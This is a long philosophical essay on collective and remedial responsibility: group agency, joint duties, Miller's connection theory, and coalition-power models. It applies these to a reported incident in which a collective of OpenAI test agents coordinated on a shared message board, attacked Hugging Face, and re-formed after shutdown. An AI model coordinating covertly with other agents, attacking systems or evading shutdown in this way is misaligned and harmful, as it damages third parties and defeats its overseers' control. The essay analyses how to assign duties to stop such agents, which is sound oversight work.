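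A weakness of Collins's argument is that its first premise is nearly true by definition. She counts a group as an agent once there is a commitment to making its beliefs and aims consistent as a whole, and she holds that a rule by which a majority decides for the group implies such a commitment. Any group that acquires a real decision procedure therefore becomes an agent and stops being a counterexample. For a borderline collective, we then have to ask whether its voting rule or planning agent amounts to a decision procedure, which may be as unclear as whether the collective is an agent. Collins also restricts her conclusion to very large groups that plainly are not agents, such as humanity or carbon emitters, and leaves open whether smaller groups can have duties.

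Wringe would say that a demand on a group can guide its members even if it cannot guide the group. Collins answers that if aliens broadcast the order "halt climate change" to everybody, no individual could act on it directly, because it far exceeds what any individual can do. People would first have to work out smaller tasks for themselves, and Collins takes these tasks to be the obligations. I think this answer is right, but it matters less than one might expect. As Lawford-Smith remarks, she and Wringe agree about what individuals should end up doing, and disagree about whether an obligation of the group explains it. *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents* (Wringe 2025) argues that there is such an obligation because people can appropriately feel a collective regret about a harm that they could have prevented by forming a group. This kind of evidence is hard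 to apply to AI agents, because nobody knows much about their regrets.

### Replacing the group's duty with duties of its members

In 1970 Virginia Held described seven strangers in a subway car. The second smallest attacks the smallest and strangles him over several minutes while the other five watch. None of the five could have stopped the attack alone, but two or more together almost certainly could have, without serious injury. Held concludes that we would hold this "random collection" of people morally responsible for failing to act as a group.

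Schwenkenbecher agrees that the bystanders did wrong but denies that the group did, because there was no group agent. She thinks they had a joint duty, one that several individuals hold together, much as two people can dance together without forming a further agent. In her own example, five passers-by see a car crash in which the driver will die without immediate help. Two secure the road, one calls the police and an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid.

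Someone who shares a joint duty must contribute until she has reason to believe either that the goal has been achieved or that people whose help is necessary will not give it. If everybody refuses, this seems to excuse everybody. Schwenkenbecher partly closes this loophole by requiring each person to make a reasonable attempt to persuade the rest. Sean Aas, in *Distributing Collective Obligation* (2015), thinks that even a reasonable belief that the others will do nothing is not an adequate excuse. He also concludes that an unorganised collection of individuals can itself be an agent with obligations.

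Lawford-Smith abandons the idea that the group has a duty and offers two solutions instead. The first is for people to become more responsive to one another, so that when somebody starts to restrain an attacker, the others see what help is still needed and provide it. This works when everyone shares an aim and can see what to do, as in the subway car but not in the case of climate change. The second is for complicated tasks, where individuals have duties to take steps towards forming a group that can decide and assign roles. They can signal that they will cooperate if others do, respond when someone makes a start, and persuade the reluctant. Such a step may be as small as a nod, although she concedes that these steps do not guarantee a working group.

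Frank Hindriks proposes a similar duty to join forces. When no individual has enough control to prevent a harm, each must approach others, persuade them to contribute, and then make a coordinated effort with them.

Lawford-Smith acknowledges a drawback of her view. A hundred people, on a hundred consecutive days, each drop litter into a small lake, and the fish eventually die. Each is answerable for littering, but the penalties for a hundred small acts will probably not add up to the value of the fish. The group had no duty to protect the fish, so nobody breached one. She also cannot call the loss "avoidable", because no agent had control over it. Many people will find this hard to accept, and she thinks that is why other philosophers believe such groups have duties.

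### When the members are AI agents

On each of these accounts, the group cannot have the duty, so its members have duties instead. This works in the subway car because the bystanders are ordinary adults, but the members of an AI collective may be no more capable of having duties than the collective is. Schwenkenbecher holds that only moral agents can have moral duties, and Fourie thought it unlikely that any current AI system is a moral agent. If none is, the AI agents in a current collective cannot have a joint duty either.

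The case against AI agents having duties is not conclusive. They respond to requests, commands and advice, practices that Collins associates with obligation, and some left the message board on ethical grounds. But Collins treats the capacity to decide as necessary for having obligations, without claiming that it is sufficient. Moving the duty from the board to its 1,200 members would still assign it to entities whose capacity for duties is disputed.

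If the agents have no duties, "the members must organise" becomes a specification of how the agents should behave, and somebody else has the duty to build them that way. Schwenkenbecher's rule for contributors could go into an agent's instructions almost unchanged. It requires each contributor to keep helping until the harm has been averted or they have reason to think that the others they need will not help. But if an agent broke the rule, the sensible response would be to retrain or restrict it and to ask its developer how the fault got through testing. Collins, following Peter Strawson, distinguishes making demands of someone from managing or handling a thing, and retraining or restricting the agent would be managing it.

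It is also doubtful whether the specification should tell agents to organise. The July agents were already very responsive to one another, which helped make the attack possible. Lawford-Smith's first solution relies on people who are disposed to be good, but the agents' most widely shared aim was to pass a test. OpenAI's plan to teach its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources would probably make them less responsive to one another. If an agent had objected to the intrusion, a duty to join forces would have required it to win over other agents and coordinate a response. Its developers might reasonably prefer it to stop work and alert a person, because an agent that can recruit others is dangerous whenever its judgment is bad.

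### Duties of a collective and duties about it

A collective's own duties are different from duties about the collective, which belong to a person or an organisation and may require stopping what the collective does, watching it, or repairing the damage. The agency objection limits only who can have a duty, not what the duty can be about. The operator of a dam has duties about a river, even though the river is not an agent. So even if the objection is entirely sound, it gives no reason to doubt that OpenAI had duties about the agents on the message board.

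In the theatre example, the parents have a duty about the noise whether or not Wringe is right that small children can have obligations. Schwenkenbecher's criticism of the example still limits what such a duty can require, though. Nobody can have a duty to ensure that a collective never does harm, because that is not in anyone's power. An operator's duty has to consist of things it can do, such as keeping agents apart, reading their messages, revoking their credentials and ending their runs. Operators usually have more control over their agents than parents have over their children. A company could still object, for instance, that it did not know what its agents were doing or that the precaution would have cost too much, but such objections concern the particular duty-holder and would arise in the same way if everybody agreed that the collective was an agent.

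The agency objection can arise again where no single party controls enough of the collective. Suppose that agents belonging to forty companies are overloading a public database, and no company could prevent this by withdrawing its own agents. Saying that the companies must stop it together assigns a duty to a group that has no way of making decisions. Lawford-Smith would reject this for the reason she rejects duties of humanity, and Collins might as well, although she has much larger groups in mind.

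Here, however, it makes sense to turn to the members, because they are companies, which can make decisions and respond to others. Each can announce that it will limit its agents if the others limit theirs, help to set up a body that assigns quotas, and keep to its quota unless it has good reason to think that too few of the others will. The accounts of joint duties, collectivisation and joining forces are therefore more useful for the agents' owners than for the agents. They do not fully settle which of the forty companies should act first. Schwenkenbecher thinks that those with the greatest capacity to start joint action have the most stringent duties to do so, while David Miller and Iris Marion Young also consider factors other than capacity.

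## How to choose who must act

When several companies could each do something about a harm, telling them that they all have a duty may lead to no action. Miller (2008) argues in *Global Justice and Climate Change* that if the duty to prevent climate change belongs to "human beings collectively", nobody has a defined task, and each person can pass the responsibility to somebody else. He therefore looks for principles for deciding what each party has to do. His general answer for remedial responsibility is the connection theory.

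### Miller's six links

Miller first set out the theory in *Distributing responsibilities* (2001) and developed it in a 2007 book about the duties of nations. On his definition, a party does not share its remedial responsibility equally with everybody else. Something must therefore connect this party, more than others, to the people who need help. Miller lists six possible links:

- Causal responsibility: out of the many conditions that produced the situation, the party's conduct stands out as a cause.
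- Moral responsibility: the party was at fault, for example because it harmed someone recklessly or broke an existing obligation.
- Outcome responsibility: the harm resulted from the party's own decisions in a way that a reasonable person would have foreseen, whether or not the party foresaw it.
- Benefit: the party gained from the situation, even if it did nothing to cause it.
- Capacity: the party is able to provide the remedy.
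- Community: the party belongs to the same community as those who need help.

A shop that wins its rival's customers by selling better goods is outcome responsible for the rival's losses, although it did nothing wrong and owes no compensation. In other cases, an outcome responsible party does owe compensation for a side effect it never intended. In *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Brooks illustrates the community link with Miller's example of a missing child. Everybody nearby has a reason to join the search, but the parents have a further reason because the child is theirs.

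*Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice* (Dzah 2017) gives an example in which the links point to different people. Three siblings are home alone, and six-year-old Joe scatters his toy soldiers across the living room. Joe made the mess, but it may be ten-year-old Joan's turn to tidy up, and the parents may have left fifteen-year-old Jane in charge. Dzah distinguishes identifying the responsible person, which can be correct or incorrect, from assigning responsibility, which can be justified or unjustified. If the parents made Jane tidy up only to get back at her for something else, the assignment would be unjustified.

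Brooks reports that Miller thinks "there is no algorithm" for settling such disagreements, that no link always outweighs the others, and that people must rely on their intuitions about which link matters more. This is a limited problem, because for Miller the urgent need justifies imposing a duty on somebody, and the links only help to choose whom. But relying on intuitions leaves room for self-serving argument. In his climate lectures, Miller remarks that countries in negotiations tend to choose the principles of justice that suit them best. He adds that a country that argues from principle can at least no longer propose that everybody else should act while it does nothing.

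### Brooks's objections

In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities* (2002), Thom Brooks objects that, under the theory, a state could cause deprivation and be to blame for it, yet have no remedial responsibility. He adds that no international mechanism makes states give the help they owe or holds blameworthy states to account.

Miller can accept that a guilty state may escape the duty to repair, because the state is still to blame and may owe compensation to whoever did the repair. The lack of an enforcement mechanism is as much a problem for any rival theory. For climate change, Miller suggests an international body that sets targets, monitors compliance and identifies defaulters, while the states that comply make their trade agreements conditional on others complying too. The problem is less severe for companies, because they mostly operate under courts and regulators.

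In *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities* (2011), Brooks finds a flaw in the procedure and proposes one with two tiers. Dzah quotes him as arguing that if a nation lacks the capacity to help, it is "nonsensical" to weigh the other considerations. Dzah's version first identifies every nation with enough capacity, then uses the other considerations to choose among them. A nation has enough capacity if helping would not push it below a minimum, such as the level needed to meet its members' most basic needs.

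This seems right about who should do the work, and Miller might accept it as a clarification, since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. But it would be a mistake to rule out the parties that fail the test. A company that cannot rebuild somebody else's servers can still pay for the rebuilding, and one that cannot pay now may be able to pay later. A company may also be able to do only part of a repair, so a single test at the outset could exclude parties that could help.

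Brooks also objects that Miller considers only nations. He argues that Miller's reasons for giving weight to shared nationality apply equally to members of the Catholic Church and perhaps of a profession, and that such groups can also relieve suffering. He presents this as an extension of Miller's position. The extension is necessary for AI because most of the parties are companies. It also lets the community link apply in some AI cases, since security specialists at competing firms share a profession and often warn one another about software weaknesses.

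Other critics dispute Miller's account of how nations come to be responsible. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice by David Miller*, Akhtar (2009) questions whether the members of a nation are like-minded enough to answer for one another's actions. In *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, Steinhoff (2014) argues that Miller's models of collective responsibility fail for groups of any kind. The six links can be applied to companies without those models, because companies have directors and managers who make decisions for them.

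### Effectiveness and social structure

Robert Goodin argues that a duty should go to whoever can discharge it most effectively, rather than being assigned by the parties' connections to the victim. He points out that the party who caused a harm may not be the one who can now remedy it. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defends public welfare benefits by arguing that collective action through the state is the only realistic way of helping the poor, or at least by far the most effective.

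Effectiveness differs from capacity because it also depends on coordination. Fifty people on a beach may each be able to rescue a drowning swimmer, but if each expects someone else to go, nobody does, and if all of them go, they get in one another's way. A lifeguard solves this problem even if others there are stronger swimmers. By this reasoning, a clear assignment can itself be a reason why one party has the duty and the others do not. But effectiveness does not determine which harms to deal with first, or whether the assignment is fair to the party that receives it.

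Iris Marion Young developed her social connection model for structural injustice, in which many people acting within accepted rules together put others in a vulnerable position. She describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat and faces homelessness because of ordinary decisions by landlords, employers and planners, none of whom has wronged her. Young contrasts the model with blame and legal liability in five respects:

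- Finding some people guilty does not absolve others who contribute to the injustice.
- The model calls into question background conditions that judgments of blame take as normal.
- It looks forward more than back.
- Those who contribute share the responsibility. Each bears it personally, but nobody bears it alone.
- People can discharge it only by acting together.

In Young's account, what each person should do depends on their power over the structure, the privilege they gain from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act with others. The encyclopedia entry objects that Young still relies on causal histories to identify who contributes, and that a structure that causes harm may also cause things people value. The second criticism matters for AI agents because the persistence and readiness to collaborate that made the July attack possible also help make agents useful.

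In 2021 Goodin and Christian Barry argued against Young's sharp line between individual responsibility for past structural injustice and collective responsibility for preventing it in future. A company that ran agents without monitoring them helped make a bad practice normal. It may owe something for that, in addition to its duty to join others in changing the practice. A practical reason to agree with Goodin and Barry is that if this duty replaced what companies owed for the past, they would have an incentive to describe their own failures as structural.

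Marion Smiley, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, suggests weighing capacity, cost, fairness, the obligations of membership and judgments about causes together instead of making one principle primary. She also insists that remedial duties can't be settled one at a time. Because money and moral energy are limited, people have to argue openly about which projects matter most and divide the duties with all of them in view. Her proposal is harder to apply than Goodin's and, like Miller's appeal to intuitions, offers no formula. One way to make it usable is to apply different principles to different questions. Capacity may be the best guide to who should stop the harm now, and fault to who should pay for it, while Young's model suits the question of who should change the practice that produced it.

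Recent work on AI has taken up Young's ideas. Sietze Kai Kuilman considers harms that are difficult to trace to any one party because they stem from the whole sociotechnical system around autonomous machines, which includes firms, users and rules as well as the devices. He argues that somebody needs to carry responsibility for building and maintaining that system, and proposes those who have accumulated the most power, influence and privilege from it. Buddeberg, in *Shared Responsibility for the Use of AI*, argues for a shared responsibility to test the development and use of AI systems, and the norms that guide them, against the standard of justice.

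Kuilman's criteria overlap with Miller's, since privilege is a kind of benefit, and power and influence usually bring capacity. Kuilman's criteria fit slow problems, such as whether developers should train models to be so persistent, or what the industry should disclose about its failures. They are less useful during an attack, because the richest and most influential company may be unable to stop a group of agents that belongs to someone else.

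### What "best placed" means

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if fault were the main criterion for AI, the firms that design and run agents could point to the agents' autonomy to escape liability. The paper instead proposes considering each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. Assessing these would mean looking at the party's access to information about the agent, its power to alter the agent's design or operation, and its technical and financial means. When deciding who is best placed to bear the duty, it helps to assess access, knowledge, authority and cost separately, because each requires a different kind of evidence.

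Access is the technical ability to change the situation, through credentials, administrator rights or control of the machines. Account records show who should have it. A drill is better evidence, because somebody must end a real run while others watch. Shutdowns can be incomplete, as in July, when OpenAI at first missed one version of the models it was shutting down.

Knowledge includes what a party could easily find out as well as what it already knows. Alert logs and messages show who learned what, and when. A company should not be able to avoid responsibility for monitoring agents in future by claiming ignorance of something that ordinary monitoring would have revealed.

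Authority is the right to act, and it comes from contracts, job descriptions and the law. Asking who may order a halt and who may overrule that order helps identify who has it. Authority and access don't always go together. A firm under attack might be able to get into the attacker's servers and shut them down, but it would usually have no right to.

Cost covers money, effort and any harm the action would do to others. It is the hardest of the four to establish, because it requires estimating what would happen if a party acted. Miller faces this difficulty when he interprets a country's capability as the cost of cutting its emissions by the cheapest route, which he would have an independent body calculate. He also notes that governments already publish costed plans to convince their own citizens that change is possible, and have no incentive to exaggerate the costs in them. Similarly, a company's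 budget for pausing tests, drawn up in a normal month, is better evidence of the cost than the figure it gives after an accident.

Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, thinks that what an agent can contribute to a remedy may be much easier to identify than how much it contributed to a problem or gained from it, because nobody can separate one agent's part from the rest of a complex system. This is true of access to an AI system, which is largely a matter of record, but less so of cost.

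A party that lacks one of the four parts may still have a duty to obtain it or to help someone who has it. Anyone who knows about a dangerous group of agents but cannot reach them should tell the operator. An operator who can reach its agents but does not know what they are doing should monitor them, and an employee with access and knowledge but no authority should report the problem to someone who has it. An organisation whose staff hold all four parts between them, as OpenAI's did in June, is still best placed to act, and it has a duty to connect those people.

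### The links in the Hugging Face incident

The table applies Miller's links to the main parties in the July attack. The supplier is JFrog, whose storage software the agents used as their message board.

| Link | OpenAI (developer) | Hugging Face (victim) | JFrog (supplier) | METR and Redwood investigators | Public authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Strong: trained the agents and ran the test | Weak: gaps in its security let them in | Some: its software had flaws | None | None known |
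| Moral | Plausible: staff let the test continue after the June alert | No clear fault | Depends on what it knew about the flaws | None | None known |
| Outcome | Strong, given the earlier warnings | Some, towards its own users | Some, towards its customers | None | None |
| Benefit | From developing persistent agents, not from the attack | None | From selling the software, not from the attack | Research findings, but no payment from OpenAI | None |
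| Capacity | Could end the runs and search the records | Could rebuild its servers and replace credentials | Could correct the software for every customer | Could explain the agents' conduct, but not stop it | Could demand evidence and penalise companies |
| Community | Same industry, and a customer of Hugging Face | Its users | Its customers | Fellow researchers | The public they serve |

The links give more sensible results when applied to each task separately than when used to choose one party to repair everything. OpenAI has the most links and the strongest ones, but in July only Hugging Face could rebuild its own servers.

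Stopping the agents was OpenAI's job by every criterion. For the servers, capacity points to Hugging Face, the victim, while causal, moral and outcome responsibility all point to OpenAI. It makes sense for Hugging Face to do the work and for OpenAI to owe it the cost. For the storage software, capacity alone is almost enough to assign the task to JFrog. Even if JFrog could not have known about the flaws, its other customers stayed exposed until it corrected them.

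The task of explaining the incident to the public is harder to assign. OpenAI had by far the most access and knowledge, but also an interest in a favourable account. The outside investigators were more independent but had little time and a limited brief. Miller's list of links does not include impartiality, which may matter as much as capacity for this task. State attorneys general can press a company for answers, but they began with much less information than OpenAI or the investigators.

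Hugging Face's causal link to the attack also calls for some caution. Its security gaps helped make the attack possible, as an unlocked door helps make a burglary possible, but few people would make the householder share the burglar's duty to return the goods. The gaps do connect the company to its own users, whom it had a duty to protect and warn.

Causes can be difficult to trace within a collective. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that in a system of many AI agents a chain of responsibility may have no unique and logical end. Investigators might find a single culprit, but more often they will have to settle on a reasonable compromise among several contributors, and evidence that somebody ran agents under negligent policies could shift the blame. In July this hardly mattered, because the causal trail from any of the 700 agents led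 to OpenAI. If the agents had belonged to many owners, causation would have been a much poorer guide to who must act, and the choice would have had to depend more on capacity.

### Objections to giving duties to the capable

A party that has to act because it is able to may reasonably feel penalized for its competence. Miller takes this complaint seriously when he discusses proposals to make the richest countries pay the most for climate change. Their citizens may think they earned their wealth and see no reason to bear more simply because they succeeded. For countries above the poverty line, Miller proposes equal sacrifice, under which each bears the same cost per head, although some cut their emissions further because they can do so more cheaply. Companies have no obvious equivalent of cost per head, but the principle shows that one can give the most work to the party that can do it most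 easily without making that party lose the most.

Miller is also reluctant to make willing parties do the share of those who default. He thinks it unfair, and it gives defaulters a reason to do even less. He makes an exception when disaster is near, because consequences may then outweigh fairness. This exception usually covers stopping an attack in progress, but it does not cover paying year after year for monitoring that a competitor neglects.

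If those able to act have a duty to do so, companies also have a reason to make themselves unable. An operator could keep few logs, run its agents through a subsidiary with no money, or build a system that nobody can switch off. Even an honest operator may notice that monitoring creates work, because any problems it finds must be reported. Miller discusses a similar worry, that countries with high emissions seem to benefit from their past neglect if everyone's sacrifice is measured from today. One of his solutions is to measure from an earlier year, such as 1990, so that a country whose emissions have grown since then would have to reverse that growth as well as make its share of the cuts.

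A similar approach would work for AI agents. One could judge an operator's capacity as of the day it launched them, assuming it had the logs and controls a careful operator would have had. If it actually lacked those controls, somebody else may have to stop the agents, but the operator would owe the cost. Miller concedes that backdating capacity makes the calculation harder, perhaps too hard for a practical agreement. With software, it is simpler to require the controls before launch.

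When several parties can help, each may wait for another to act. Miller rejects the idea that each party need only match the others' average effort, because the more conscientious would then do less, lowering the average until everyone did as little as the worst. Miller argues that once the work is fairly divided, each party should do its full share whatever the others do. A state may sometimes threaten to withhold its share to get others to contribute, but it must still do its share if the threat fails. This assumes that someone has already divided the work. Iwaki proposes a democratic forum where those concerned could agree on a fair distribution, and might decide that who can do what matters more than who contributed how much. A forum could not do this in the hours after an intrusion, but it could draw up a list of who should do what beforehand.

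Finally, the wrongdoer may escape the cost. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, describes a widespread view that how fair it is to make people pay compensation depends on how responsible they are for the harm. A rule based only on capacity would conflict with this view. Miller's lectures suggest a way to avoid the conflict, which is to use different principles for different burdens. Future cuts in emissions could follow equal sacrifice, while the societies that have recently emitted the most would pay the most towards redress for past damage. For AI agents, the corresponding rule is to repair the harm first and recover the cost from the wrongdoer later.

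### Repair first, with an order of defaults

The rule works only if the repairer can later prove what the repair cost and find somebody who should pay. The repairer must therefore be able to keep records, and acting must not count as admitting fault or giving up a claim. Even then, recovery may be slow, and the volunteers who cleaned the German wiki are unlikely to sue a large company over some evenings' work. Dzah's minimum also applies here, so a party should not have to advance money if doing so would ruin it. A small victim may therefore need someone else to pay at the start. How far the law allows claims for repair costs is a separate matter.

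If nobody can find the wrongdoer, those who benefited may be the ones who should pay. Couto defends a version of the beneficiary-pays principle, on which those who gain from a wrong should bear the cost of putting it right even if they did not commit it. She concludes that people who accept a certain argument for strict liability (liability without fault) have a strong reason to accept the parallel argument for making beneficiaries pay. Companies that earn money from AI agents could contribute to a common fund for harms caused by agents whose owners are unknown. But this extends the principle from gaining by a particular wrong to gaining by a risky business, and people who accept the principle might reject the extension.

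An order of default duty-holders would deal with the problem of waiting. For AI agents it might run as follows:

1. Whoever runs the agents stops them, preserves the records and warns those affected.
2. Whoever runs the system that the agents are damaging blocks them there and repairs it.
3. Whoever supplies a service that the agents depend on, such as the model, the hosting or the shared software, corrects it or withdraws it.
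4. A public authority steps in, directly or by order, and recovers its costs where it can.

The operator and the victim should act at the same time, because the victim may not know who the operator is. Otherwise, each party takes over when the one above it is missing, refuses, or fails to answer within a set time. The order ranks parties first by their control over the agents. When the agents have one owner, this usually also favours the party with the strongest causal link. English practice with dumped waste is similar. Besides deleting the edits, the moderators of the German wiki could have gone to the company that provided the agents' internet connection and, if it did nothing, to an authority with a duty to reply.

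Following the list can cause harm. A supplier that withdraws a service may hurt thousands of innocent customers, and the July attack showed that a provider's safety filters can obstruct the victim's own repairs. Suppliers would therefore need to be able to cut off particular accounts and quickly recognise defenders. The list also doesn't always settle who must act. When the agents of forty companies overload a database, all forty companies rank first, and choosing among them requires knowing which combinations of companies would be enough to end the overload.

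## Calculating who has the power to prevent a harm

Suppose the agents of forty companies are overloading the database, and it would recover only if at least ten companies withdrew their agents. Any ten companies could end the overload together if the other thirty would not send more agents. If the others might fill the freed capacity with more agents, ten would no longer be enough. Computer scientists who study multi-agent systems, in which many programs or people act at once, have turned judgments like these into exact definitions.

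### Coalitions that can rule out an outcome

Their models contain states of the world, a set of parties, and the actions open to each party in each state. The parties' actions together determine the next state. A harm is a set of states, such as every state where the database is down. A coalition is any set of parties.

Let H be the set of states in which the harm occurs. A coalition C can rule out the harm in state q if its members have a joint action that keeps the resulting state outside H, whatever the parties outside C do. The coalition is minimal if no smaller set of its members could do the same. When a danger lasts over many steps, the members need a strategy, which fixes what each of them does in every state. The strategy must keep every later state outside H, whatever the other parties do.

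In *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings* (2013), Bulling and Dastani call a minimal coalition "weakly responsible" for the outcome. Their "most responsible coalition" consists of the parties that belong to every minimal coalition. If one of these parties refuses to act, the others cannot prevent the harm. In the database case, no company belongs to every possible set of ten, so none is indispensable.

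The definition doesn't refer to a group's beliefs, aims or decisions, so ten strangers can be a coalition as easily as ten departments of one firm. If the coalition consists of companies, the model represents the AI collective only by the actions its agents might take. As long as the list of those actions is correct, it makes no difference whether the agents form a group agent.

According to Dastani and Yazdanpanah's *Responsibility of AI Systems* (2022), this approach also assumes that the coalition's members can communicate and form joint intentions. This assumption matters when there are several ways to prevent the harm and everyone has to choose the same one. Lawford-Smith's doubt about whether an uncoordinated group can try to do anything therefore still applies to strangers, but much less to companies that can contact one another.

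The definition has no moral content. Bulling and Dastani imagine two drivers who will crash if both drive, and a relative who could prevent the crash by poisoning the second driver. Each of the three is a minimal coalition that can prevent the crash. The calculation lists who could act, but deciding who should act still depends on who is best placed.

### The same power, looked at afterwards

The same idea of power can serve as a test for blame. In *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2018) call a coalition blamable for a statement if the statement is true but the coalition had a strategy to prevent it from being true. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) distinguish forward-looking responsibility, which covers every way a game could go, from backward-looking responsibility, which covers only the way it went.

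Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, state the connection as a theorem:

*A group is backward responsible for a state of affairs, given the history that led to it, if and only if it was forward responsible for that state of affairs in at least one state of that history.*

In the paper, a group is "forward responsible" for a state of affairs if it is a minimal coalition able to keep that state of affairs from ever occurring. Whether the group is charged with using this power is a separate question. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, because a group passes the backward test if, at some earlier moment, it had the power and no smaller group did. An informal version in the paper instead requires that no smaller group had the power at any point in the history. The equivalence fails on that version, since a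 pair who could have prevented the harm together on Tuesday would not count if one of them could have done so alone on Monday.

The theorem also requires a member who cannot tell two states apart to do the same thing in both. In the paper's example, four leaders visit a king. N and E carry pills with 1 and 3 grams of poison, and W and S carry pills with 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Four grams of either substance are lethal, but each gram of one cancels a gram of the other. N and E can slip their pills into the king's wine first, and then W and S can do the same. All four do, and the king dies from the 4 grams of antidote left over.

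S and any one of the others could have saved him, and so could N, E and W together. N and W could have saved him by withholding their pills, but only if they had known that E would put his in. If E had also withheld his, S's 5 grams alone would have been fatal.

Not knowing a fact removes the power to prevent a harm, in this sense, only when the right action depends on that fact. A laboratory that cannot tell a dangerous test from a harmless one can still prevent the harm by halting every test. By this definition, OpenAI's leaders had the power to prevent the July attack even though they did not know about the message board. Few people would accept a duty to halt everything, because too much would be lost, and the definition does not account for that loss.

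Messages can also change what a party is able to do. Dastani and Yazdanpanah describe two self-driving cars, one red and one blue, approaching a pedestrian. The red car can see her, but a building blocks the blue car's view. Without a warning, they say, the blue car has no strategy for avoiding her and it is unreasonable to hold it responsible. With a warning from the red car, the blue car would have such a strategy and could reasonably be held responsible.

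*Quantified Degrees of Group Responsibility (Extended Abstract)* (Yazdanpanah and Dastani, 2018) defines a "functional" degree of responsibility, which measures a group's potential to reach a state in which it would have the power to prevent an outcome, even if it lacks that power now.

### Responsibility voids

A responsibility gap in a group decision is also called a responsibility void. A standard candidate is List's court, which finds a defendant liable although each judge thinks the defendant is not liable.

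Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees deny that the case is a responsibility void if judges may vote insincerely. According to *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021), Braham and van Hees hold a member co-responsible if another eligible vote would have been better for avoiding the decision. Each judge could have voted against liability on all three points, but none did, so on this view all three are responsible.

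The problem with this solution is that a judge who misreports her view of the contract to steer the verdict breaches another duty, as does an AI agent that misreports its checks on transactions. Anyone who relies on such checks needs honest answers to each question, so insincere answers can hardly count as an acceptable way to prevent the outcome, and the void returns. The case is less puzzling on the coalition definition, which assigns the power to pairs of judges, since any two could have blocked the verdict by rejecting the same point.

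Duijf and Van De Putte prove that some procedures that decide by criteria permit voids even if insincere voting is allowed. Voids cannot arise when the rule that turns the group's opinions into a decision is monotonic, which means roughly that satisfying a criterion never counts for a decision in one case and against it in another. Braham and van Hees show in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, for a large class of situations, non-dictatorial procedures can exclude voids only by allowing different people to be responsible for different features of the outcome.

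The order in which people act can matter as much as the voting rule. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) consider people who each act once, in a fixed order, and see all earlier actions. A person is responsible for a bad outcome if, given what others had already done, she could have acted in a way that would have prevented it whatever anyone did later. Diffusion, the opposite of a gap, occurs when several people are responsible for a bad outcome.

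In one example, a salsa team must send a woman and a man in the same colour to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles each own a red, a white and a blue costume. If they dress without consulting one another, nobody can guarantee a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, either man could match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If Bob and Charles choose first, Ann can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible. The best order is for the person whose choice is sufficient to secure a match to choose last, when she has the information she needs.

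Having the parties act in sequence doesn't always give one of them the power to prevent a harm. In many American states, a condemned prisoner escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor agree. Either can refuse, so neither can guarantee alone that the prisoner is spared, whoever decides first. Together they can, which makes them a minimal coalition of two. A shutdown procedure that needs two companies' consent has the same weakness, and giving either company the power to halt the agents alone would remove it.

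### Putting numbers on a duty

These definitions treat power as all or nothing, but real precautions often fail. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. Braking would fail to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they collide. Mu and Najib assign 0.64 of the responsibility to the first car and 0.24 to the second, because the first had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88 because there would still have been a 0.12 chance of a collision if both had braked.

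They divide the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that Yazdanpanah and colleagues also use. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when the parties join a group one by one, taken over every possible order. In the story of the king, S gets half the responsibility and the other three get a sixth each.

Expected cost is a better guide than shares for choosing a duty-holder. In an invented example, a group of AI agents will cause harm costing 100 unless someone stops it. The laboratory that runs the agents can halt them at a cost of 5. The host of their communication channel can close it at a cost of 2. The target of the attack and the company that issues its credentials can block the agents only by acting together, at a total cost of 5. The minimal coalitions are therefore the lab alone, the host alone, and the target with the issuer.

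The lab notices the danger with probability 0.9, the host with probability 0.3, the target with 0.8 and the issuer with 0.5, all independently. If only the lab has the duty, it acts at a cost of 5 with probability 0.9, and otherwise the harm occurs at a cost of 100. The expected cost is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5. The target and the issuer both notice with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

| Who must stop the agents | Chance of acting | Expected cost |
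|---|---|---|
| Lab | 0.9 | 14.5 |
| Target with issuer | 0.4 | 62 |
| Host | 0.3 | 70.6 |
| Host, with a duty on the lab to alert it | 0.93 | 9.31 |
| The same, if the group re-forms half the time | 0.93 | 55.81 |

The host has the easiest remedy but usually misses the danger. The Shapley value does not reflect this. For the three minimal coalitions, it assigns five-twelfths of the responsibility each to the lab and the host, and one-twelfth each to the target and the issuer.

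Suppose the lab must alert the host whenever it notices the danger, at a cost of 0.5 per alert, and the host acts on every alert. The host then stays unaware only if both miss the danger, which has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The expected cost falls to 0.93 × 2 + 0.07 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 9.31. The host could already close the channel and lacked only the lab's information, so a low-cost duty to share it makes the lowest-cost remedy usable.

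In the last row, the agents find another channel half the time after the host closes the first. Each closure then costs 2 plus an expected harm of 50, and the total is 0.93 × 52 + 7 + 0.45 = 55.81. A halt by the lab is again the best of these assignments. The alerted host is the better choice only if the agents find another channel after less than about 5.6% of closures.

Estimating this rate requires knowing how often such groups come back, but not whether the group wants to survive or its members are each looking for help separately. In July 2026 the agents had a new board within two days of OpenAI resuming its tests, though one episode is a poor basis for a rate.

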